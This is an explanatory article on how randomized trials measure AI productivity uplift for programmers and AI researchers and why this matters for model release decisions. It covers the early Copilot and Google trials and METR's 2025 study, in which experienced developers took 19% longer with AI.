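# Randomized trials of AI assistance for expert programmers and researchers, and their use in model release decisions

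## What productivity uplift means and how a randomized trial measures it

Before releasing a new model, an AI company may want to know how much it would speed up AI research, if at all. This effect is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person or team achieves with an AI system than with a stated alternative, such as no AI or an older model. Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure uplift with randomized controlled trials, which randomly assign people or tasks to the AI or the alternative. The early trials studied programming, which makes up a substantial part of AI research and is easier to time than most of the rest.

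Productivity uplift matters for release decisions because everyone who obtains a released model can use its abilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as choosing ideas, designing experiments and writing the code for them, running the experiments and analyzing the results. A model that sped up this work would bring AI's benefits sooner, but also capabilities useful for weapons of mass destruction, possibly faster than safety research or public institutions could adjust. The paper leaves open whether the net effect would be good. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can restrict access if it misjudged the effects. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone can download them, run and modify the model, and keep their copy. Several companies' safety policies include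 thresholds for research acceleration, and applying those thresholds requires an estimate of how much a model speeds up research.

### The missing comparison

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in 90 minutes with AI. The uplift depends on how long the same fix would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. Having the developer repeat the fix without AI wouldn't show this, because they already know the solution and would work faster. Timing a different developer or a different bug wouldn't show it either, because skill and difficulty vary.

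*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that trials of this kind rest on the potential outcomes framework. Every task has two possible completion times, one with AI and one without, and a study can observe only one of them. It therefore can't measure the effect of AI on a single task, but it can estimate the average effect over many tasks. If a coin flip decides which tasks get AI, both groups should have roughly the same mix of hard and easy bugs, and of good and bad mornings. A gap between the two average times that is larger than chance would produce can then be attributed to the AI.

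Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not does not establish that AI caused any difference between them. Early adopters may be more skilled or more motivated, and a firm that buys AI tools may reorganize at the same time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, gives this problem as the main reason to randomize. Asking people how much faster they work with AI is easier still, but they can be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

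Researchers running a randomized trial must choose which tools the comparison group can use. One of the 16 trial practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete and other aids long before AI assistants, so uplift is always relative to some existing tool. By 2026 most programmers used AI every day, so a comparison group without AI would be working in a way that many had given up. *Cyborg evals* proposes trials that compare people using the next generation of models with people using the current one. These trials would measure marginal uplift, the gain from a new model over the best tools already available. If existing tools make a researcher 1.5 times as fast as working without AI, and a new model makes the same researcher 1.8 times as fast, the marginal uplift is 1.8/1.5, or 1.2.

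### What to randomize

The best-known trial randomized individual tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organization METR, had 16 developers list real work items from their own software projects and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each item, whether the developer could use AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, which largely removed differences in skill between developers from the comparison. The 16 developers yielded 246 observations.

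The weakness is that developers choose which tasks to submit, knowing they may have to do them without AI. In METR's second trial of this design (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Timing each task also becomes harder when developers run several coding agents at once, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. A developer who works on something else while an agent runs may not know how many minutes to count toward each task.

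Randomizing people avoids much of this. Each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing, so participants have no reason to hide particular tasks, and the researchers can count a whole week's output, including the effects of rearranging the week's work. But METR notes two drawbacks. People who dislike the idea of weeks without AI will not sign up, and the design has less statistical power, meaning less chance of detecting a real effect. Programmers differ so much from one another that a trial needs many of them to detect the AI's effect. Measuring skill and AI experience beforehand, and balancing the groups on them, recovers some of the lost precision.

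The third option is to randomize whole teams or firms. Colleagues share code and tips, so a worker in the no-AI group may benefit from a colleague's use of AI, and the comparison then understates the AI's effect. Assigning everyone who works together to the same group, called cluster randomization, limits this problem. It also captures gains that appear only when a team reorganizes around the AI, so it comes closest to answering the company's original question.

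Randomizing whole teams requires a larger sample, because teammates' results tend to be similar and each person therefore adds less information. By the standard formula, with ten people per team and a correlation of 0.3 between teammates' results, 200 people in 20 teams provide about as much information as 54 unrelated people. An AI company would also have to keep half its teams from using its best tool, possibly for months. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an easier alternative. Companies often release products in stages anyway, and if the order does not depend on who would benefit most, researchers can compare the groups that have the product with those still waiting.

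### What to count

Becker and colleagues measured the time each task took, and defined the tasks before random assignment. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code, code commits or pull requests (bundles of changes that a programmer submits for review), but AI can increase all of these without more work getting done. It may write longer code for the same function, or lead a programmer to split one change into three. Defining tasks in advance leaves less room for this, though a developer with AI may still add documentation or tests that the task did not require.

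Completion time also doesn't measure quality. Some developers in METR's second trial said that their finished work differed between the two conditions. If so, a difference in time might come with a difference in quality, in either direction. The guidelines recommend that graders score the work without knowing whether AI helped to produce it.

Employers ultimately care about value. In a 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR defined this as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and acknowledged that respondents find it harder to think about than speed. A trial can't measure value directly, as it can time. It can approximate value with expert ratings or, in a business, with revenue, but the value of a month's research may not be clear for years.

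### Four kinds of uplift

To see how much these measures can differ, consider a researcher who spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and the other four choosing questions, designing experiments, and reading results. An AI tool doubles the speed of coding and does nothing for the rest. The arithmetic follows an example in a METR (2026) note on how people change their tasks when AI makes some of them faster.

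Speed uplift is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day writing code and four on other work, and AI doubles coding speed but doesn't speed up the other work. The speed uplift for a piece of code is 2. The uplift for the whole day depends on whether we measure the work of a day before AI or a day with AI. The work of the pre-AI day now takes six hours instead of eight, a speed uplift of 1.33. If the researcher still spends four hours on each kind of work after getting AI, the new day produces twice as much code. That day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the speed uplift is 1.5.

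Value uplift is the factor by which the total value of work done in a period rises, allowing for changes in which tasks get done. It lies between those two figures if the researcher knows what AI is good for and divides the day sensibly. The old-day figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the tasks that AI has made faster. The new-day figure is too high because it counts the extra code at the hours it would have taken without AI, as if the researcher would have thought it worth those hours. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of code and other work, value uplift is √2, or about 1.41.

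The gap can become very wide. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) write that one of them began making personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working app in a single attempt. The agent cut the work from months to minutes, an enormous speed uplift. Yet he had made almost no such apps before, which is evidence that they were not worth much to him. They call such work "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick.

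Researcher uplift is the factor by which one researcher's total useful output rises. Kwa (2026), also writing for METR, defines it as how many times faster researchers would have to work, at everything they do, to match the benefit of the AI. This is the "serial" version; the "parallel" version is how many times as many researchers would be needed to match it. For one researcher, researcher uplift equals value uplift if the study covers the whole job, but the two differ if it covers only part. For example, if AI doubles the value of a researcher's code, value uplift is 2 for the coding, but researcher uplift is 1.41.

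Kwa's simplest formula is U = M^β, where M is the factor by which code output rises and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. It assumes that code and other work can partly substitute for each other. If instead each extra unit of code is useful only with a matching amount of thinking, researcher uplift falls to the old-day figure of 1.33, and even instantaneous coding would at most double a researcher's output.

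AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI progress speeds up. It is even smaller than the researchers' speed-up, because progress also depends on computing power, which a coding tool does not supply. Kwa estimates it with a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which multiplies the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55 by the increase in computing power raised to the power 0.45. If computing power is unchanged, a researcher speed-up of 1.41 gives an AI R&D acceleration of 1.21. The table adds a second case, in which coding becomes eight times as fast.

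| Measure | Coding 2 times as fast | Coding 8 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed uplift, one piece of code | 2 | 8 |
| Speed uplift, the old day's work | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Speed uplift, the new day's work | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Value uplift and researcher uplift, whole job | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| AI R&D acceleration, same computing power | 1.21 | 1.77 |

Under these assumptions, doubling the rate of AI progress requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are guesses, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modeling. The definition of acceleration is also unsettled. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of "effective compute", roughly computing power adjusted for better algorithms, but still found signs that some forecasters had understood it differently. According to METR's survey report, an individual's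 value uplift is also only a proxy for acceleration, because it leaves out changes in how a company organizes its research and any research that AI systems do on their own. A trial that times coding tasks measures the top row of the table, but the company wants to know about the bottom row.

### Reading the results

Trials usually report a percentage change in time, which is easy to misread. The speed factor is the time without AI divided by the time with it. The three results below recur in this literature and come, in order, from Becker and colleagues' trial, from the developers who returned for METR's second trial, and from an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types.

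| Reported result | Time with AI, if time without is 1 | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19% more time | 1.19 | 1/1.19 = 0.84 |
| 18% less time | 0.82 | 1/0.82 = 1.22 |
| 55.8% less time | 0.442 | 1/0.442 = 2.26 |

Finishing a task in 55.8% less time means working more than twice as fast, though people often call it "56% faster". Results from studies that count output need no conversion, because finishing 26% more tasks in the same hours is a factor of 1.26. METR writes a time saving with a minus sign, so its "speedup of -18%" means tasks took 18% less time.

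A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For the 18% saving, it runs from 38% less time to 9% more, or from 1.61 down to 0.92 as a speed factor. The data are therefore compatible with a large gain, no gain, or a small loss. Such intervals are asymmetric because researchers commonly compute them on the logarithm of time and then convert the ends back. They account only for chance variation, so a badly designed trial with thousands of participants can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

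Compliance is how closely participants keep to their assigned condition. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labeled, developers used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 where it was not. If those recordings are typical, permission to use AI raised its use by about 78 percentage points instead of 100, and the effect of using AI was roughly 1.3 times the effect of having permission. The guidelines recommend reporting both effects. The effect of permission is more useful for deciding whether to provide a tool, because people outside a trial also don't always use the tools they are given.

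A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Randomization does not correct this, because it balances only the people and tasks that enter the trial. If the developers who gain most from AI do not take part, or participants withhold the tasks on which it helps most, the trial may correctly measure the uplift for the people and tasks it includes but underestimate it for programmers in general.

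## 2022 to 2024: the first trials of coding assistants report gains

The first randomized trials tested tools that were simple by 2026 standards. GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft released to the public in June 2022, could suggest anything from the rest of a line to a whole function but, unlike a coding agent, did not run or correct the code. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested Copilot and similar assistants with freelancers and with employees at Google and three other large companies. Most of the trials reported gains, although a small laboratory study from 2022 found no significant difference in completion time. These trials provide little evidence about how much a current model speeds anyone up, but people still quote their figures, and later researchers used their methods.

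### A web server in JavaScript

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing website, in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. Most were between 25 and 34 and lived in India or Pakistan, and on average they had been coding for six years. Forty-five of them, chosen at random, received Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web as usual.

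All participants had to write the same small HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's requests for pages. This simplified version only had to turn a request, supplied as text, into the right response, without using a network. Participants started from a skeleton of the code and could see the twelve tests that their program had to pass. Their time was measured from when they received their copy of the files to the first version that passed all twelve. Faster participants earned more, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

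Those who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes for those who finished without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, so people with Copilot could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 9 times as fast. Four people, all without Copilot, needed more than 300 minutes, but the result held up when the researchers excluded them.

Only 35 people in each group finished. The averages cover 78% of one group and 70% of the other, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the people compared are alike. Copilot may have helped some slower programmers finish who would otherwise have given up. If so, it saved more time than the averages suggest. Five people in the Copilot group also started without it because they had not completed the sign-up, which would also make the estimated saving too small.

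Afterwards the researchers asked the Copilot users how much the tool had raised their productivity. They showed the other group a demonstration video and asked how much it would have helped. Both groups said 35% on average, which is odd because only the first had just worked with Copilot. The tool had apparently more than doubled the users' speed, so they underestimated its effect. METR's developers in 2025 thought that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

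One of the paper's four authors worked at Microsoft, two at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and one at MIT, so the company selling Copilot had a large part in choosing the task used to test it. The paper cautions that the benefit may differ in other languages and on large shared projects, and that the experiment did not examine code quality.

### Ten files at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) replaced the web-server exercise with a more involved task, meant to be closer to Google engineers' daily work. They gave 96 full-time Google engineers ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and asked them to add a service that records messages from a fictional product. The engineers had to search Google's codebase, learn its conventions, write and edit code, and update the tests. All were proficient in C++ and had worked at Google for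 at least a year.

The trial covered three tools in Google's own code editor. One completed code as the engineer typed, another adjusted pasted code to fit the code around it, and the third turned a written instruction into a suggested edit. Half the engineers, chosen at random, had to turn the tools off.

Engineers who finished the task with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those who finished without it. Individual times varied far more, from 4 minutes to four and a half hours. By chance, the AI group also had more engineers who normally coded for five hours a day or more (44%, compared with 28% of the other group), and these engineers were about 32% faster at the task with or without AI. After adjusting for coding hours, seniority and experience with AI tools, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%, with a confidence interval from 40% less time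 to 3% more. An analysis without these adjustments gave 26%. A simple comparison of the two groups was statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the adjusted result narrowly missed it.

Google built the tools, which were unavailable to developers outside the company, and employed both the researchers and the participants. A separate team recruited the participants, but Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that this could not remove the risk that comes with evaluating their own company's tools. They also warn that a result from the summer of 2024 may not hold for later tools.

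### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers over months of ordinary work, which experiments that last an afternoon can't do. It used trials that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer had run while deciding whether and how widely to adopt Copilot. After exclusions, the data covered 4,867 developers. The headline result is a 26% rise in "completed tasks", the paper's main measure, which counts the pull requests each developer completed per week.

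The table gives the estimates for developers who used Copilot. Its intervals and weights follow from the published standard errors.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers analyzed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Comparison | Access or no access | Access or no access | Earlier or later access, at most about six weeks apart |
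| Weekly pull requests per developer before the trial | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Estimated rise among users | 27% | 18% | 54% |
| 95% interval | 2% to 53% | -19% to 55% | -30% to 138% |
| Weight in the combined result | 64% | 30% | 6% |

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company ended the trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot too. Accenture held training sessions and asked managers to encourage their teams to use Copilot, and take-up there leveled off at just over 60%.

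Developers chose whether to use Copilot, so comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection bias that randomization is meant to remove. The researchers also made a comparison of this kind, tracking how output changed when people adopted the tool. It showed gains of 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture, compared with randomized estimates of 27% and 18%. If the randomized estimates are right, these figures were too low for Microsoft and too high for Accenture, so no simple correction would have fixed them.

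The alternative is to use the random offer of Copilot as what economists call an instrument. The calculation for Microsoft's first 29 weeks shows how this works:

1. Ignore who used Copilot, and compare everyone to whom Microsoft offered it with everyone else. The group with the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests.
2. Work out how much the offer changed actual use. Most people signed up late, and the published estimates imply that, averaged over the 29 weeks, the offer raised the share of developers using Copilot by about 18 percentage points.
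3. Assume that the offer did nothing for people who did not take it up. The 18% must then account for the whole difference, so divide 3.9% by 0.18. The result is a rise of about 22% for each user.

The assumption is plausible at Microsoft, where the offer was an email. It is less plausible at Accenture, where the offer came with training and attention from managers, which might change how people work even if they never open Copilot. The result also applies only to developers who used Copilot because of the offer, and others might gain more or less. Cui and colleagues counted anyone who had ever tried the tool as a user, including people who soon dropped it, so steady users may have gained more than the estimate.

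Dividing by a small number magnifies the error as well as the effect. At Microsoft, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, grew from 3.8 percentage points to 22. For Microsoft and Accenture together, the estimated increase in output was 4.7% from the offer alone (standard error 3.6) and 20% for users (standard error 14), and neither is clearly different from zero.

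To improve the estimate, the researchers also used data from after the comparison groups gained access, and gave more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot, such as March 2023 at Microsoft. They then averaged the results from the three companies, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. This produced the 26% figure, with a standard error of 10.3, giving an interval of about 6% to 46%. Without the weekly weights, the same data give 19% with a standard error of 15, which is compatible with no effect. The weighting is reasonable, because weeks in which both groups used Copilot equally provide almost no information about its effect. But the 26% figure depends on the weighting, and because nobody registered the trials in advance, readers can't check whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results.

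The evidence is also weaker than the total of 4,867 developers suggests. The manufacturer supplied 62% of them but only 6% of the weight in the combined estimate, because its groups differed in access to the assistant for only a few weeks. Pull request counts are also noisy. About two-thirds of developers' weekly counts were zero at Microsoft and the manufacturer, as were 87% at Accenture.

Accenture began a fourth trial in April 2023 and abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, Copilot was estimated to reduce pull requests by 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main result because records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including it lowers the combined estimate of the gain to 21%.

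### How the companies and their developers differed

Pull requests involve different work at Accenture than at Microsoft. Accenture's developers mostly change their clients' live systems, and each change goes through several rounds of review, which helps explain why they completed so few pull requests. They may also use a wider range of programming languages, including rare ones that Copilot had less training data for. With only three companies, the researchers could not tell which of these differences mattered, or whether the estimates differed by more than chance.

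The effect on quality may have varied as well. Accenture's Copilot users ran 92% more builds (a build turns code into a working program), but the proportion that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have accepted suggestions and then run a build to see whether the code worked. At Microsoft, the build success rate barely changed, and the share of pull requests that reviewers approved rose by about 10%.

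Less experienced developers seemed to gain more from Copilot. Cui and colleagues compared developers by experience only at Microsoft, because no other company supplied the necessary data. They split developers at the median length of service, which was somewhere between two and four years. Copilot raised pull requests by 39% among newer employees and 13% among longer-serving ones. It raised them by 40% among junior developers and 7% among senior ones. Either gap could have been due to chance. Longer-serving developers were also more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it, which lowered their average because they still counted as users.

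Peng and colleagues had found something similar among the freelancers. Each extra year of experience reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, though this result too fell just short of statistical significance. At Google, senior engineers appeared to benefit slightly more than junior ones, but that trial was far too small to settle the question. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that beginners benefit more. If they do, an average over a whole workforce overstates how much the same tool would help the experienced people who lead AI research.

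The companies designed and ran the Copilot trials, as Demirer emphasized to MIT Sloan, but they collaborated with Microsoft on all of them, and two of the paper's six authors worked there. However, the paper includes the unfavorable trial at Accenture, which its authors could have left out on the grounds that it was abandoned.

### Short tasks and pull requests

The freelancers and the Google engineers both worked on code that was new to them, and their tasks had a clear end point. Both conditions favor an assistant. Someone new to a piece of code spends much of the time looking things up, and a suggestion can save the search. A small web server is also a common exercise, and Copilot was trained on public GitHub code, which probably included many similar programs.

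Maintaining a large codebase differs from the work in these two experiments because the maintainer often knows where a change belongs and which unwritten conventions it has to respect, and a mistake may surface only months later. Both experiments stopped timing once the code passed the tests, so they did not measure the effects of mistakes found later. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on their own projects, which suggests how much these differences can matter.

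The company trials did cover ordinary maintenance, but they counted pull requests, which also rise when developers split the same work into smaller pieces. One Microsoft developer completed 892 pull requests in a single week, which can hardly all have been ordinary pieces of work. Cui and colleagues assume that a company's habits keep the typical size of a pull request steady. That was reasonable before Copilot, but a tool that makes it easier to write code might change those habits. The measured gain also depends on what one counts. In their other measures, commits (the smaller steps saved along the way) rose by 14% and builds by 38%, though the estimates are too imprecise to make much of the difference.

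Later data somewhat ease the concern about splitting work into smaller pull requests. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, examined two open-source projects that make software for running language models. As AI tools spread, completed pull requests per month rose 21-fold in one project and 18-fold in the other. Their median size hardly changed, so splitting is unlikely to explain the growth. But the number of contributors also rose steeply, and there was no comparison group, so the share of the growth due to AI is unknown.

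More elaborate scores can also be misleading. Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *One Developer Is All You Need*, followed one engineer at a Brazilian bank who used AI agents to do a four-person team's project. The engineer's score per hour, based on the complexity of the finished work, rose more than fivefold in nine weeks. Part of the rise came from a shift toward user interface work, which the bank's scoring system rates more highly. AI companies that track lines of code have a similar problem.

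### Why the results are hard to add up

Li and colleagues summarize the early experiments as showing gains of "26–56%". This range combines a rise in output with a fall in time, which are not the same unit. Converted to factors, the results look like this:

| Trial | Reported effect | Factor | 95% interval for the factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | 55.8% less time on one task | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
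| Paradis and colleagues | 21% less time on one task | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more pull requests per week | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |

The Google trial measured coding time and the company trials measured weekly output, so the close match between their results may be an accident. Saving 21% of coding time would raise a week's output by about 26% only if developers coded all week. If coding took half the week, and each pull request still needed the same amount of meetings, planning and review, the gain would be about 12%.

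*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts. A typical study used about five. Even "task completion time" could mean measured minutes, a developer's estimate of the percentage of time saved, or agreement with a statement on a questionnaire. The reviewers concluded that they could not combine effect sizes, so they recorded only whether each result was positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

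On that count, 63% of the results were positive and 10% negative. However, the positive share was 71% for results based on developers' perceptions and 55% for those based on objective measures. Much of the optimism in this literature thus comes from self-reports. The studies also included little discussion of the circumstances that might explain their disagreements. Of the 27 designed to study productivity, 12 discussed no such factors. The other 15 identified 44 factors in total, nearly half of which came from METR's 2025 trial.

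Counting results only by direction treats a gain of 2% the same as one of 56%. Wittig and colleagues classified results that had a statistical test by whether the effect was significant. Under that rule, Google's adjusted saving of 21% would count as no effect and the 26% gain from the company trials as a positive effect, even though the two are nearly equal when expressed as factors.

One way to combine results measured in different units is to divide each effect by the spread between participants. Li and colleagues cite an analysis that did this for 29 studies and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. This supports the view that the assistants helped on average, but it does not give a speed factor, because the time saved depends on how much times vary within a group. Among Google's engineers, whose times varied widely, a gain of 0.33 would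 correspond to about 20% less time. In a group whose times varied half as much (on the logarithmic scale that such trials use), it would be about 11%.

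## Early 2025: experienced open-source developers take 19% longer with AI

In a trial published in July 2025, METR timed 16 experienced developers on real tasks in code they already knew well. The early trials had either timed programmers on an invented task or counted the output of real jobs. METR's trial ran from February to June 2025, with AI tools close to the best then available. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed that it had.

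### Why METR ran a productivity study

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It argues that the world needs early warnings based on evidence, because events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious. Donations fund its work, and it has not accepted money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

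The speed of bug fixes is relevant to catastrophic risk because of its connection to AI research. Becker and colleagues told the developers that they wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research, because models could then help build better successors and progress could accelerate sharply. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes tracking such acceleration as "a top priority" and the trial's method as a promising source of early warning.

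METR already tested models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a computer can usually score automatically. Its instructions to the developers listed several weaknesses of benchmarks. The tasks are often artificial. An AI agent may fail because of a flaw in the software that connects it to files and tools, rather than a limitation of the model. Benchmarks also stop being useful quickly, because models go from making some progress to scoring almost perfectly.

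Timing people who use AI seemed likely to stay useful for longer, because even a weak model can help a little, a strong one may still need a person, and the person can help a model that gets stuck. The design lasted about a year, until developers' unwillingness to work without AI undermined METR's repeat of the trial.

### The developers and their projects

METR recruited developers through its professional networks, programming forums on Reddit, and messages to contributors to popular GitHub projects. Of the 51 who filled in a preliminary survey, it selected about 20 who had a substantial record on their project and time to take part. Some dropped out early. METR later stopped collecting work from three others, two because their projects had paused development and one because of widespread cheating, and excluded their tasks from the results.

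The remaining 16 typically had more than ten years of experience as software engineers. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged about ten years in age and 1.1 million lines of code. They included the main compiler for the Haskell programming language; scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library; and jsdom, which a participant describes on domenic.me as an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR preferred projects relevant to AI research but did not require this, and at least 40 of the 246 tasks came from machine-learning libraries.

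METR paid developers $150 an hour, mostly for work they would have wanted to do anyway. The tasks took two hours on average, so the time spent on them cost roughly $74,000. METR considered paying a bonus for each finished task to encourage speed, but decided against it because developers might have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards. Hourly pay avoided that problem but gave developers no financial reason to hurry, with or without AI.

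### From task list to recorded time

Each developer began by listing bugs to fix, features to add and other work on the project. METR asked for at least ten items totaling 20 to 40 hours, broken into pieces of no more than two hours where possible. About half of the tasks had never been on the project's list of open issues, but all were changes the developer wanted to make.

Before learning which tasks they could use AI for, the developer estimated how long each would take with and without it. One task was to fix a function for splitting text into sentences, which wrongly counted each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

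The developers completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. Developers could do their tasks in any order and sometimes worked on several at once.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. When it was not, they had to avoid all generative AI, including autocomplete based on a language model. They could still use search engines, some of which have AI built in.

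The developers did most of their AI work in Cursor Pro, a code editor, and METR bought subscriptions for the 13 who did not already have one. Cursor is a modified version of the editor VS Code with a built-in chat window and coding agent. The developers mainly used it with two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly all (93%) had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR therefore trained each developer live until they could prompt the agent on their own code, accept its changes and undo them. During the trial, it also emailed developers tips if it noticed from a recording that they could easily improve.

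Developers submitted each finished task as a pull request, which another contributor usually reviewed. They then reported how long they had worked before the review and how long they spent on changes after it, counting only active work and not time spent waiting for a reviewer. Including the later changes let METR measure some of the extra work caused by poor code, which the earlier timed experiments had missed. These changes took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

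Developers also typically recorded their screens. Annotators watched 143 hours of these recordings, about 29% of all the time worked, and labeled what the developer was doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. The recordings made it possible to check the reported times and whether developers had followed the rules on AI.

### The regression

Becker and colleagues could have compared the average time in the two groups, but that would have been imprecise. The tasks ranged from minutes to many hours of work, and a few long ones landing on the same side by chance could hide an effect or create the appearance of one. They fitted this equation to all 246 tasks instead:

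log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took. AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. α is a constant that sets the baseline, δ is how much actual times change with the forecasts, and ε is the unexplained variation. β is the effect of being allowed to use AI.

The logarithms make the effect proportional to task length. A 19% increase adds about 6 minutes to a half-hour task and 46 minutes to a four-hour one, but it shifts both by the same amount on a logarithmic scale.

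Suppose one task took 200 minutes with AI and another took 30 minutes without it. We could infer almost nothing about AI from these times, because the first task may have been bigger. But if the forecasts were 180 and 40 minutes, the first task took somewhat longer than expected and the second somewhat less. The regression uses the forecasts to, in effect, compare tasks after adjusting for their expected length, so differences in size no longer obscure the effect of AI.

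The forecasts do not have to be accurate for this to work, as long as tasks with longer forecasts tend to take longer. For tasks done without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59. If the correlation was similar on the logarithmic scale, the forecasts explain about a third of the variation in times. This narrows the confidence interval by about a fifth, as much as adding 50% more tasks would.

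Developers made their forecasts before the random assignment, so the assignment could not influence them. If they had forecast afterwards, knowing that they could use AI might have changed their estimate of a task's size, and the regression could then have attributed part of AI's effect to differences between tasks.

The forecasts also correct for a chance difference in expected length. Tasks assigned to AI had an average no-AI forecast of 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the others. Average times were 34% longer with AI, but dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, so the difference in expected length accounts for most of the gap between 34% and the regression's 19%. The rest is probably due to the logarithms, which give less weight to a few very long tasks.

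The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The published result implies a β of about 0.174, and e^0.174 is about 1.19, or 19% more time. The standard error is about 0.079, so going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a β between about 0.02 and 0.33. This converts to the interval METR reports, 2% to 39% more time.

A regression on logarithms compares typical tasks, so e^β equals the ratio of the average times only if the unexplained variation is similar with and without AI. If AI made some tasks much faster and others much slower, the average time could rise by more than 19%.

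### The result and how well it holds up

The interval corresponds to speed factors from 0.72 to 0.98. An average two-hour task would take about 23 minutes longer with AI. Times with AI were longer across nearly the whole range, from the quickest tasks to the slowest, so a few extremely slow tasks do not explain the slowdown. Estimated separately, three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but each estimate rests on only about 15 tasks.

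The interval narrowly excludes zero, and its calculation assumes that the 246 tasks are independent, although only 16 developers did them. Becker and colleagues also used methods that allow for similarities between tasks by the same developer. Most of these gave similar intervals, but one, which repeatedly resampled developers and then each developer's tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval.

The choice of interval depends on whom it is meant to describe. METR randomized tasks and did not draw its developers at random from a larger population, so the narrower interval is reasonable for the effect on these 16 people. The wider one is better for generalizing to similar developers. The narrower interval's lower end is only 2%, so even modest widening could make it include no effect.

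The researchers repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Change to the analysis | Extra time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| None (main result) | 19% |
| Leave out 25 early tasks randomized by another method | 20% |
| Keep only developers who did not fail to finish any assigned task by accident | 21% |
| Keep only developers who used comparable code editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Use the length of the screen recordings instead of reported time | 25% |
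| Make extreme assumptions about tasks that nobody had reviewed yet | 14% and 23% |
| Compare simple averages, ignoring the forecasts | 34% |

Developers knew which tasks allowed AI, so they might have reported their hours differently for those tasks. The reported times could be checked only for tasks with usable recordings. On those tasks, the slowdown was 24% using reported times and 25% using the recordings, so biased reporting is unlikely to explain the result.

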